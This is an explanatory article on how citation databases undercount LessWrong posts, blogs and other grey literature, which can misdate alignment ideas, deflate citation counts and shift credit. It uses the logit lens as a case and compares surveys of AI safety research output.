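# How citation databases undercount forum posts and grey literature in tracing alignment ideas

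## Forum posts, grey literature and how citation databases work

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of its early work appeared on web forums, on personal blogs and in reports that no journal had refereed. Citation databases such as Google Scholar, Scopus and OpenAlex, which record publications and match their reference lists to one another, cover this work poorly. Anyone who traces an alignment idea using only a citation database may date it too late, find too few citations and credit the wrong people.

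In 2020 a writer under the pseudonym nostalgebraist described the logit lens, a method for looking inside language models, in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post presented an observation about GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that the writer had "not seen made elsewhere". GPT-2 works out its next word in layers, and after the last layer a matrix turns the model's internal state into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the earlier layers and got a readable guess from each. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which proposes a refinement of the method, describes these guesses as converging fairly steadily on the final answer.

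Papers have continued to use the logit lens. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how quickly researchers adopted it after 2020, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to find the layer at which a model suppresses the right answer when counting characters. Both cite nostalgebraist, so their readers learn that the idea came from a 2020 post. If a database includes these papers but not the post, a search there will return the papers but no entry for the post, even though it appears in their reference lists.

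### What counts as grey literature

Librarians use the term grey literature for writing that bypasses the usual publishing channels. *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* (Schöpfel, 2011) traces the most common definition to a 1997 conference in Luxembourg. That definition covers anything that government, academics, business and industry produce, on paper or electronically, that is "not controlled by commercial publishers". A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing must not be the main activity of the body that produces the text.

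A forum post easily passes the Luxembourg test. It fits the New York gloss less well, since publishing posts is arguably most of what a forum's operators do. Schöpfel argued that, read strictly, the definition would make most of the web grey, and he asked whether blogs, wikis and tweets are literature at all. Of the 108 people who answered his survey, mostly information specialists, more than 60% found the definition still useful, but only a third thought it precise and suited to new technology. His proposed replacement, the Prague definition, covers only works that are protected by intellectual property rights and good enough for a library or repository to collect. That second condition fits badly here because it would exclude posts that no library collects, which are among those a database is most likely to lack.

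Software engineers, whose reviews draw on a good deal of informal writing, have been more permissive. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (2017) sorts grey literature into three tiers and puts blogs in the lowest, with emails and tweets, though an item can move between tiers depending on its content. *On the Use of Grey Literature* (2020) mentions a narrower scheme that classes blogs as "grey data", but still counts them as grey literature. For alignment, the broad sense is the useful one, covering reports, drafts, blog posts and other writing issued outside journals, conference proceedings and commercial publishing.

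Alignment researchers have used most kinds of grey literature, including forum posts, personal blogs, reports on research institutes' own websites, research articles that exist only as web pages, and drafts shared by link. Databases can pick up some of these more easily than others. In *COCI*, Salatino, Osborne and colleagues (2026) observe that preprints (papers made public on a server before or without peer review) and theses increasingly sit in standard repositories and carry DOIs, which are permanent identifiers, while other grey literature remains hard to track. Shared drafts are probably the hardest. An author on LessWrong can open a draft to anyone who has the link and later withdraw that access, so a draft may shape other people's work and leave no public trace.

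### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006. According to LessWrong's FAQ, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moved to the new site in 2009. (Another line of the FAQ gives 2019, evidently a misprint.) Anyone can open an account, and the moderators welcome posts on almost any topic. They sort posts into "frontpage" and "personal", but both kinds are public. Readers can therefore tell little about a cited text from the word "LessWrong" in a reference, because the site hosts technical results, community news and a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction.

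The Alignment Forum is narrower. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. According to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, a beta version was announced on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October 2018. The same team runs the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. In the Alignment Forum's August 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team argued that immediate publication, reader ratings and easy linking would serve a young field better than journals or conferences. It hoped that the forum would become "the archive and library of the field".

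Few people can post directly on the Alignment Forum. In 2021 some 50 to 100 members could publish without review, and an administrator explains in the thread *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people. Everyone else submits a post and waits up to three days for a decision. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime and stays there even if the reviewers reject it, so rejection doesn't affect whether or when an idea became public.

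The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share one database of posts. Every new post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the same material, adds another copy. LessWrong's team also offered cross-posting to the EA Forum until it removed the feature because of bugs. One text can therefore have three or four web addresses, and a paper can legitimately cite any of them.

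The date on a post can also mislead. According to LessWrong's editor guide, if an author turns a published post back into a draft and publishes it again, the post takes the later date. An edited post can also keep its original date even though some of its text is newer. *interpreting GPT* has several additions, including one marked 17 May 2021 that links to new experiments on models the original text did not cover. Nostalgebraist labelled these additions, but other authors might not label theirs.

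The site keeps old versions of at least some posts. *New versions of posts in Map and Territory* announced a small icon beside the date that opens a post's earlier versions. At the time, it worked only for posts collected in two of MIRI's books. The developers had just replaced the text of those posts on the site with the text from the books' new editions, and they planned to extend the feature to everyone. Until a reader has checked the earlier versions, the date on a post is stronger evidence of when its author published something under that title than of when any particular sentence in it became public.

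### From a reference to a citation count

A citation count is the end product of four steps, and a citation can go missing at each of them.

1. The database takes in a document, from a publisher's feed, a repository or a program that crawls the web. The result is an indexed record: an entry with a title, authors and a date, to which citations can attach.
2. Software finds the document's reference list and parses it, which means splitting each entry into author, title, year and place of publication.
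3. The software compares each parsed reference with the records the database already holds. A DOI makes this simple. Without one, the software has to judge whether the title, names and year are similar enough.
4. The database adds up the matches for each record.

In symbols, the count for a work *w* is

$$C(w) = \sum_{d \in D} m(d, w)$$

where *D* is the set of documents the database has taken in, and *m*(*d*, *w*) is 1 if the software has matched a reference in document *d* to the record for *w*, and 0 otherwise.

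The sum runs only over *D*, which matters a good deal in a field where people argue on forums. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, cites nostalgebraist's post by name and year, as a paper would. Unless a database has indexed the J-Lens post, that citation adds nothing to the count, even if the database has a good record of the cited post.

In step 3, a database may discard a reference that matches nothing, or it may build a citation-only record from the reference. Later references can then attach to that record, so a post that no database has indexed can still have a citation count above zero. Databases also produce split records, where citations are divided between two or more entries for the same work or for its post and paper versions.

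### Four kinds of loss

An invented example helps to distinguish the things that can go wrong. In 2019, a forum user called tern publishes "Sandcastle objectives", a post about goals that a trained system abandons as soon as its surroundings change. Four later papers use the idea.

| Loss | Invented example |
|---|---|
| No record | Paper A lists tern's post correctly, but the database has no entry for the post. |
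| No match | The database has an entry, but paper B lists the post as "Sandcastle goals, blog, 2020" and the software fails to connect the two. |
| No reference | Paper C "tests for sandcastle objectives" and lists no source for the phrase. |
| No name | Paper D measures the same effect, calls it "context-bound goals" and mentions neither tern nor the post. |

The losses call for different remedies. Papers A and B cite the post, so better records and better matching can recover them. Paper C uses tern's phrase without citing the post, so only a full-text search for the phrase will find it. For paper D, someone has to read the paper and recognise the idea. Even then, it may remain unclear whether the idea came from the post, since D's authors may have thought of it independently, in which case the database has lost nothing.

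As a made-up example, suppose that 100 papers in the database use tern's idea. Twenty never name it and 15 name it without a reference, which leaves 65 that list the post. If the software matches 40 of those, the count is 40. If the database then deletes the post's record, the count falls to zero, or to whatever a citation-only record has gathered, even though the 100 papers haven't changed. A low count on its own is therefore hard to interpret, because the idea may have been neglected or the post's entry may be missing.

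Some citations could fit more than one row. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the logit lens in a footnote that reads "First introduced in the following blog post" and gives a LessWrong address, but no author, title or year. If software parses only reference lists, and the post is not also in the paper's list, the citation is a "no reference" loss. Software that also reads footnotes has only the address to match, so if the database filed the post under its Alignment Forum or GreaterWrong address, the citation is a "no match" loss instead. Split records also belong with "no match", because the software has attached the reference to a different entry from the one whose count the reader is looking at.

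### Effects on dates, counts and credit

Someone who traces an idea usually wants to find its first-proposal date, count its citations and judge who deserves credit. The first-proposal date is the date of the earliest public text that demonstrably states the idea.

"No record" is the loss that most damages the dating of an idea. If the origin has no entry, the oldest entry that a search returns is a later paper, and a hurried reader will take that paper's date as the idea's. For the logit lens, a reader who stopped at the 2023 tuned lens paper would date the idea about three years late. That paper names its source, so a reader who opens it can easily correct the mistake. The error also affects the uptake lag, which is the time from an idea's first proposal to some stated sign of adoption, such as the first paper by outsiders that uses it. Dating the proposal three years late makes this lag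 look three years shorter than it was.

"No match" does little harm when dating an idea, because anyone can still find the post's entry by searching for its title. A "no reference" paper at least contains a phrase to search for, but a "no name" paper doesn't, and if it is the oldest one in the database, readers can mistake it for the idea's origin.

All four losses lower the count, but by different amounts for different ideas. An idea that its author later wrote up as a paper has an entry that software can match easily, while an idea that stayed on a forum depends on whatever record the database happens to have. A difference in citation count between two alignment ideas may therefore reflect their publishing histories more than their influence.

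People tend to assign credit by recorded date and citation count, so errors in either can distort who gets it. In "no record" cases, credit shifts to whoever first put the idea in a paper, even if that paper carefully cited the original post. In "no name" cases, it goes to whoever wrote the paper that borrowed the idea. In "no match" and "no reference" cases, the originator more often remains visible but gets too little credit.

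Names cause a further problem because a database must match each work to the right author profile. Salatino and colleagues built software to extract organisers' names from conference announcements and link them to OpenAlex profiles. When they tested it on 40 announcements, some organisers were linked to a profile under a different name. They traced the fault to OpenAlex, which listed the organiser's name as an alias of another researcher. Those organisers were academics working under their own names, whereas nostalgebraist's post has only a pseudonym. Even a perfect record of the post would credit a profile that might not be linked to the author's other work.

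## Checking whether a database covers a forum post

The first step in interpreting a post's citation count is to check whether the database has a record for the post. That depends on what the database accepts as a document and whether it creates citation-only records. The rules give different results for a LessWrong post, a personal blog, a PDF on an institute's website and a research article published only as a web page.

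### How Google Scholar takes in a web page

Of the large services, Google Scholar is the most likely to hold a forum post, because it crawls the web for documents. However, its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to "consist primarily of scholarly articles", which include technical reports, drafts and preprints, but not news, magazine articles, book reviews or editorials. LessWrong would have difficulty meeting this requirement because it carries community news and fan fiction, though the Alignment Forum is more likely to meet it.

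The crawler first has to find the page. Google recommends that visitors be able to reach any article from the homepage in ten plain links or fewer. Each article needs its own address, and its abstract or full text must be readable without signing in or closing a pop-up.

Next, software called a parser works out the page's title, author and date. It looks for meta tags, which are lines in the page's code that readers don't see. In the scheme Google lists first, the required tags are `citation_title`, `citation_author` and `citation_publication_date`. If any of the three is missing, the parser ignores the other tags and guesses from the layout, taking the largest text at the top as the title and slightly smaller text beside it as the authors.

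When the parser guesses an article's title, it may pick the site's name if that is printed in larger type. References that give the real title may then fail to match. Google also often treats documents with the same title as duplicates, so a site whose name replaces every title can lose many of its pages from the index.

Finally, the parser reads the page's references from a list of formal citations, without commentary, under a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography". Forum authors often cite by linking a few words mid-sentence instead, so a post can have a good indexed record and still add nothing to the citation counts of the works it discusses.

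Google Scholar also groups the versions of a work and pools their citations, according to its *Publisher Support*. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, a guide to the tags, says that it treats pages at different addresses as one work if their content is very similar. It should therefore group the copies of a post that appears on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong. It is less likely to group a post with a paper that its author later made from it, especially if the paper has a new title.

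An institute's PDFs are the easiest to get indexed. Google Scholar tells individual authors to upload a searchable PDF with a clear title, the authors' names and a reference list, and to link it from a publications page. The crawler should normally find the file within several weeks if it is no larger than 5MB. For personal blogs and web-only articles, indexing depends more on how the author builds the page. Some publishing tools write the metadata tags automatically. Quarto's *Creating Citeable Articles* shows a single setting that does this.

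### Gwern Branwen's tags

Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays on his personal site, described in a LessWrong comment how he got them into Google Scholar. He copied tags from the scientist Michael Nielsen's websites, which he knew Google Scholar listed. The ten tags that eventually seemed to work included the three essential ones and one giving the address of the full text. Several of the others were the kind social networks use to build link previews. Branwen wasn't sure which tags were necessary. The preview tags were probably irrelevant, because Google doesn't name them among the schemes it supports.

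Gwern occasionally merges entries for his work that Google Scholar has treated as different works. He also searches for "gwern" and checks every hit by hand to find papers that have used his datasets and other material. Authors can merge their own records through a Google Scholar profile, but someone tracing another person's post has to find the split records and combine their citing papers, counting each paper only once.

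Branwen thought crawling was not the obstacle, since Google Scholar seemed to build on Google's ordinary web crawl. His experience suggests that tags are an easy fix for a personal site full of essays, but it is weaker evidence about LessWrong, where Google might read the tags correctly and still decide that the site is not mainly scholarly.

### The EA Forum listing of 2022, and the forums since

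Slattery (9 November 2022) reported in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* that posts from the EA Forum had turned up in his search results while he was looking for recent behavioural science papers for a newsletter. Many of the titles were wrong. He couldn't tell whether Google Scholar was listing every post or only some, or why one particular post ranked first for "effective altruism".

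One commenter used the "site:" operator, which limits a search to one website, and got about 48 results. This count is a poor measure of coverage because, according to Google, the operator searches only the primary version of each work, and the count is usually an estimate from a small part of the index. Another commenter replied that Alignment Forum posts had been visible in Google Scholar for some time.

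The commenters offered two explanations. One, who worked in search engine optimisation, thought that Google's software had classified the posts as scholarly and extracted their titles from the pages' code, which would mean the records were indexed. Another had cited EA Forum posts in his own academic articles and thought that Google was finding them through citations like his, which would mean the records were citation-only. The wrong titles fit the first explanation somewhat better, because a title copied from a paper's reference list would usually be right. Nobody in the thread tested either explanation.

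JP Addison, who was working on the EA Forum's software, considered adding the tags. He worried that Google might treat them as spam, since most of the forum's content isn't academic. He had the code ready within days but didn't say in the thread whether he used it.

LessWrong seems to have been no further along in a thread that apparently dates from 2026. Yalvacer, a LessWrong user, complained that the site, and especially the Alignment Forum, needed a citation generator. Others discussed adding Google Scholar tags to the site. Yalvacer wondered whether only curated posts should have them, while another user argued that 100,000 or so extra records would make little difference to Google Scholar. A third offered to review and accept the code for a citation generator if someone else wrote it.

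Anyone can check a post's tags by opening it in a browser, viewing the page's source code and searching for `citation_title`. If the tag is there, Google Scholar has better information about the post but may still leave it out. If the tag is missing, the parser may still have produced a record by guessing.

### OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar

OpenAlex, a free database run by a non-profit, relies mainly on records made by others. According to its *Getting indexed*, works enter through sources such as Crossref and DataCite, which register DOIs, and through thousands of repositories. Its *Overview* also mentions public information from the web, but says that OpenAlex holds noisier sources to a higher standard. A LessWrong post normally has no DOI and isn't in a repository, so it has no obvious route into OpenAlex unless its author also publishes it somewhere like arXiv.

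OpenAlex's treatment of references matters even more. Its *Citations* page says that "references to unknown works are dropped", so if OpenAlex has no record of a forum post, it discards even correct citations to it. A search that finds nothing therefore shows that OpenAlex has no record of the post, but not how many papers cite it. Surveys of the whole field that use OpenAlex miss these citations too.

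A database can also miss a citation because it lacks the citing paper's reference list. OpenAlex takes many reference lists from Crossref, but publishers do not always supply them to Crossref. Crossref's *I know my paper was cited* gives this as one reason an author's citation count can stay at zero. OpenAlex fills some gaps by extracting references from open-access PDFs.

Citation databases are more likely to cover reports than posts if an institute puts the reports in a repository. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists arXiv and Zenodo among the inputs, and Zenodo issues DOIs for reports. But an ordinary search can miss a report that OpenAlex holds. As OpenAlex's *Repositories* explains, an overhaul in November 2025 put repository records that matched no existing work into a separate "expansion corpus". API searches leave out that corpus unless the user adds the setting `corpus=all`. Unmatched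 records collected since then go into the main corpus, so whether a report shows up can depend on when OpenAlex collected it.

DOIs can also create split records. If a repository gives its copy of a published paper a new DOI and leaves out the publisher's, OpenAlex treats the copy as a separate work.

Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, draws on a wider range of sources. *About Semantic Scholar* describes an index of more than 200 million papers from publishers, data providers and web crawls. An older Semantic Scholar FAQ, which the website beSpacific reproduced, asked anyone reporting a missing publication to send a public link to a PDF, and ruled out additions from social sites such as ResearchGate. If those rules still hold, there is a clear way to request the addition of an institute PDF, but not of a forum post or web-only article.

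Semantic Scholar's figures give some idea of how many references a database fails to link to a record. *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?* (Haupka, 2025) compared the two services on about 37.5 million journal articles from 2015 to 2023. Semantic Scholar counted some 994 million references in these articles and linked 897 million of them to another record in its database, leaving about 10% unlinked. The unlinked share was about 19% in the social sciences and 9% in the physical sciences, which include computer science in OpenAlex's scheme.

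Some publishers withhold their reference lists, and other references fail to match for ordinary technical reasons, so these percentages do not measure missing grey literature. The same calculation isn't possible for OpenAlex, because its total of about 983 million includes only references it linked. Haupka also found references on Semantic Scholar's website that were missing from its API, so it helps to note whether a count came from the website or the API.

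His comparison is a blog post, but it has a DOI, which gives it a route into OpenAlex that an ordinary LessWrong post lacks.

### Scopus, Web of Science and DBLP

Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases that select journals, conference series and books through editorial review. A LessWrong post, a personal blog or a PDF on an institute's website is not part of any such source. A web-only article can be included if the editors have accepted its journal.

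Scopus and Web of Science keep information about cited works that they haven't indexed. Scopus lists these works as "secondary documents", and Web of Science includes them in its cited reference search. Although these are the two most selective services, this makes them more useful than OpenAlex for finding citations to a forum post. The entries depend on the wording of each paper's reference, so one post may appear under several titles or spellings.

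DBLP is a computer science bibliography that covers journals, conference proceedings and arXiv preprints. It relies on other services for citation data. It can help a reader find the published version of an idea that began as a post, but not the post itself.

The table shows what these rules lead one to expect.

| Service | LessWrong post | Personal blog | Institute PDF | Web-only article | Trace of a cited work it doesn't hold |
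|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Possible but unpredictable | Possible, helped by tags | Likely | Possible, helped by tags | Often a citation-only record |
| Semantic Scholar | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely without a PDF | Unlinked references |
| OpenAlex | Unlikely | Possible with a DOI | Possible through a DOI or repository | Possible with a DOI | None |
| Scopus | No | No | No | Only in a selected journal | Secondary document |
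| Web of Science | No | No | No | Only in a selected journal | Cited reference entry |
| DBLP | No | No | Unlikely | Only in a covered journal | None |

### What coverage studies measure

An older comparison by OpenAlex put Google Scholar at 389 million works, OpenAlex at 263 million, Scopus at 97.3 million and the core of Web of Science at 92 million. These totals go out of date quickly and depend on what each service counts as a work. OpenAlex now reports over 320 million works of its own, while Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, put the figure above 460 million after the November 2025 update. The expansion corpus probably explains much of the difference.

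*NLP-Powered Repository and Search Engine for Academic Papers* (Zhang, Hu and Quan, 2024) summarises two studies of database overlap by Martín-Martín and colleagues. The 2016 study took 64,000 highly cited documents from Google Scholar and found that almost half were missing from Web of Science. The 2018 study found that Web of Science and Scopus missed between 8.6% and 28.2% of highly cited work in the social sciences and humanities.

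More recently, the Emerging Technology Observatory removed Web of Science from a merged collection of scholarly records that now holds over 280 million articles. The observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports a loss of roughly 7% of publications, spread fairly evenly across regions and fields. Web of Science evidently added little that the other sources lacked.

All these studies compare databases with one another, so a forum post missing from every database in a comparison doesn't affect the result. Even a study that finds excellent coverage of alignment papers could miss most of the posts those papers build on. To measure coverage of posts, a study has to start from a list of posts.

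### A test with 20 posts

Google advises website owners to check their coverage by searching for several dozen titles. A reader can do a smaller check by searching for 20 posts in each of the six services.

1. Choose 20 posts that are at least a year old and have distinctive titles, and write down each post's author, date and address. Ten should appear in the reference list of at least one paper. The other ten should be posts that no paper is known to cite.
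2. Add three well-known arXiv papers as controls. If a service holds plenty of computer science but a search fails to find them, the search itself may be at fault.
3. Search each service for the exact title in quotation marks. In Scopus, include secondary documents, and in Web of Science, use the cited reference search as well. In OpenAlex, repeat the search with the expansion corpus included.
4. Search by address. In Google Scholar, combine the "site:" operator with a few words from the title, and do this for each website that carries the post. Where a service has no address search, check the links in any records that the title search returned.
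5. Sort each result into one of the four categories below, and save the query, the date and a screenshot.

| Category | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Indexed record | One entry that links to the post and gives the right title, author and year |
| Citation-only record | One entry with the post's details but no link to the text; Google Scholar labels these "[CITATION]" |
| Wrong or split record | An entry with a wrong title, author or date, or several entries for the same post |
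| Nothing | No entry under the title or any of the addresses |

Two citation-only records for one post belong in the third category, because a reader would need to combine them before using the count.

Dividing the posts into cited and uncited helps show how a service finds them. If it has records for several uncited posts, it is probably indexing the pages directly. If it has records only for the cited ones, it may be relying on papers' reference lists. This would be a simple test of the two explanations that Slattery's commenters proposed.

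Twenty posts are enough to reveal a large gap, but not to estimate coverage precisely. Suppose a service has no record for any of *n* posts drawn at random. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest share of all such posts that it could still cover is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives 26% for 10 posts, 14% for 20 and about 5% for 60. Posts that a reader already knows are also likely to be more famous than average, and papers are more likely to cite them, so the test will probably overstate coverage.

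### Choosing a service

Google Scholar is the best place to start looking for papers that cite a particular post, because it has the broadest coverage and can find papers that mention the post in their text. The cited reference search in Web of Science and the secondary documents in Scopus are good second checks for anyone with a subscription. Semantic Scholar is useful for comparing the reference lists of individual papers. DBLP can show whether a preprint later appeared at a conference.

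OpenAlex is a good choice for counting citations to the paper version of an idea, or for assembling a large set of papers to search by other means, but a count of zero citations for a forum post in OpenAlex is close to meaningless.

The drawback of Google Scholar is that other people may be unable to reproduce its counts. Zhang and colleagues criticise its lack of transparency about what it covers and how often it updates. Google Scholar warns website owners that articles can drop out of the index if the crawler can't reach them. Corrections to records usually take six to nine months, and updates on very large sites may take several years. Authors can also merge records. The same search can therefore return a different count a few months later even if nobody has published a new citation.

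Anyone who reports a Google Scholar count should give the date and exact query, and keep a list of the citing papers so others can check them. OpenAlex also changes daily, but anyone can download and share its data. Haupka used its August 2025 snapshot, so another researcher with that copy can repeat the count.

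## Estimating how much alignment research a paper-only count leaves out

Searching a database for 20 posts can reveal a gap in its coverage, but estimating how much of the field is missing requires counting both posts and papers. Most counts of AI safety research include only papers. Three projects also collected posts, and one of them published data in 2022 that allow a rough estimate. Posts made up about 75% or about 29% of the research, depending on which papers one includes.

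### Surveys that count only papers

The most recent survey, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences. From the titles and abstracts, the model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The researchers caution that a large part of safety work appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. They present their figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, not of the field's size.

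Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together, using papers from twelve conferences. They started with 102,329 papers, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model judge whether each match was relevant. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched keywords from both fields.

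They gave three reasons for leaving out arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. Preprints haven't passed peer review, so they may be a poor guide to who takes part in a research community. Many preprints later become conference papers, so the same work could be counted twice. They also thought they couldn't feasibly find every relevant preprint without following links between works, and following links would have built into the data some of the connections they wanted to measure.

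These reasons make sense for a study of collaboration, but they are weaker for tracing ideas, where the early version matters most and a reader can remove duplicates by hand. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they miss journals, workshops, technical reports, influential preprints and everything before 2020. They also cite an Alignment Forum post themselves when they mention outer and inner alignment (roughly, whether a system's training goal is the right one and whether the system actually learns it). Their reference list names the forum as the post's author, so even a database that matched the citation perfectly would not credit the person who wrote it.

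The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has the largest count. It trained a model to identify AI safety research in its merged collection of scholarly records. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the figures now cover 2019 to 2024 but doesn't give a new total for AI safety. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors and says they make up 21% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000.

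The field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main repositories, so ETO had to write its own definition, as *How we define AI safety tools* explains. That definition is very broad. The research clusters in an earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Only part of this is alignment research in the narrower sense, and ETO says its model also produces some false positives.

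Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, had a similar problem with searches of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They adjusted their queries in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then used the same queries in the other two. Even so, more of the technical papers came from *Expert Systems with Applications* than from any other journal, and "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms" were among the common keywords. They also warned that a considerable amount of interesting work existed only as preprints or in blogs and their comments, making people more likely to reinvent ideas. A count can therefore include papers that have little to do with alignment while missing relevant posts.

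Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, partly addressed this problem. For AI ethics, they could use the complete proceedings of two specialist conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers. They noted that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, and added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. This brought the safety set to 1,780 papers, but they do not describe collecting blog posts in a similar way.

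ETO's total is about 25 times as large as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's. The totals cover different years, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety research. Any estimate of posts' share of the research will also depend heavily on the definition used.

### Why following citations misses posts

Another way to build a list is to start with papers known to be relevant and follow their citations. The compiler of one recent database asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for AI safety papers and combined them with existing lists to get about 350. The compiler then gathered the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 it had confidently classified as being about AI safety. The compiler acknowledged that this method would underrepresent blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv.

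The reason is easier to see in symbols. With *D* for the database's documents and *m* for matched references, as before, and *S* for the set of starting papers, the candidates are

$$K = \{\, d \in D : \sum_{s \in S} m(d, s) \geq 3 \,\}$$

A post outside *D* can't become a candidate, even if it cites all 350 starting papers. A post inside *D* may also be missed if it cites papers only through links in its text. Further rounds don't help much, because each one starts from documents the last round found and the search never leaves *D*.

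This kind of search also tends to miss earlier work, because it finds works that cite the starting papers. A post from 2012 can't cite a paper from 2018, so the search is unlikely to find the post that introduced an idea, even if the database has an excellent record of it.

Following citations backwards, from a paper to the works it cites, is a much better way to search for an idea's origin. But OpenAlex can't link a paper to a post it has no record of, so someone has to check the paper's own reference list.

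### Surveys that include posts

In 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They aimed for near-complete coverage of only one part, about 360 conventional publications from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant focus on safety. Another 570 or so items came from earlier years, other organisations and less traditional formats such as blog posts. They left web content not intended for review out of most of their analysis because they couldn't cover it comprehensively, so their published totals mostly omit the posts in the database.

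Riedel and Deibel found fewer technical safety papers in 2020 than in 2019 and couldn't explain why. They suggested that the pandemic might have slowed research, that they might have missed recent papers, or that researchers might have moved to blog posts. In that last case, a paper-only count would show a decline even if the amount of research hadn't fallen.

Their dating rule also made yearly totals unstable, because a past year's total could shrink as its preprints were published. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, but switched to the publication date once a journal or conference published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, had been available since at least 2017 but moved to 2020.

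The Shallow Review, an annual guide to technical AI safety, searches more widely. According to its *Methodology*, the 2025 edition drew on every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post under "AI", arXiv papers containing certain phrases, and all the papers of about 120 safety researchers. The team collected some 3,300 candidate links and kept 700 to 800. They say that the LLM-assisted parts of the search had systematic omissions, and that a paper or researcher's absence isn't strong evidence of irrelevance. They also left out private documents, chat servers and most policy work.

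Most of this review's growth probably came from what the team calls looking harder, not from growth of the field. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2025 edition about 800. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the count to only about 360.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is more useful for estimating the share of posts because it counts posts and papers separately. Its dataset includes text from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong, arXiv, personal blogs, reports, books, wikis and recorded talks. The table compares the surveys.

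| Survey | Sources | Filter | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model | 2,328 safety papers | Workshop papers, preprints, reports and posts |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve venues, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 safety papers and 609 mixed | Preprints, reports and work before 2020 |
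| ETO | Merged scholarly records, 2018–2023 | Trained model | About 45,000 articles | Non-English and non-public work |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Peer-reviewed papers and 35 websites, to July 2025 | Inclusion criteria | 1,780 safety papers | Posts |
| Riedel and Deibel | Safety organisations and existing bibliographies | Manual classification | About 360 core items and 570 others | Incomplete coverage of posts |
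| Kirchner and colleagues | Forums, arXiv, blogs, reports and wikis, to 2022 | Manual selection, later a classifier | 2,138 forum posts and 707 arXiv papers | Recent arXiv papers |
| Shallow Review | arXiv, forums and link lists, 2024–2025 | Language model, then manual review | 700–800 links | Policy work and private documents |

### Posts and arXiv papers in 2022

For their main analysis, Kirchner and colleagues used 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They had gathered the posts in March 2022 and excluded those tagged as events. Posts therefore made up

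$$\frac{2138}{2138 + 707} \approx 75\%$$

of the total. The 707 papers were incomplete, however. Kirchner and colleagues had started with Riedel and Deibel's database and extended it by hand, using two other bibliographies, a newsletter and papers they found themselves. When they plotted the results by year, the number of forum posts kept climbing while the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they built a classifier to look for more.

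1. They took the 707 alignment papers and 1,679 other arXiv papers that the 707 cited.
2. They ran each title and abstract through SPECTER, a model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for related papers.
3. They trained a classifier on 80% of the papers to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on the other 20%.
4. They scored every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and kept those that scored above 75%.

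The classifier was a logistic regression, which calculates a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here *x* is the list of 768 numbers, and *w* and *b* are weights learned in training.

The classifier found 4,621 papers in cs.AI, but Kirchner and colleagues don't say how many of these were among the original 707. If none were, the share of posts falls to 2,138 out of 7,466, or about 29%. If the 4,621 include all 707, the share is about 32%, so the overlap changes the estimate by only about three percentage points.

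Errors by the classifier matter more. On the test papers, it reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning it gave a randomly chosen alignment paper a higher score than a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four. Kirchner and colleagues call this good performance, and the task was hard because researchers often cite work close to their own. The classifier also reliably rejected quantum physics papers, but that was a much easier test.

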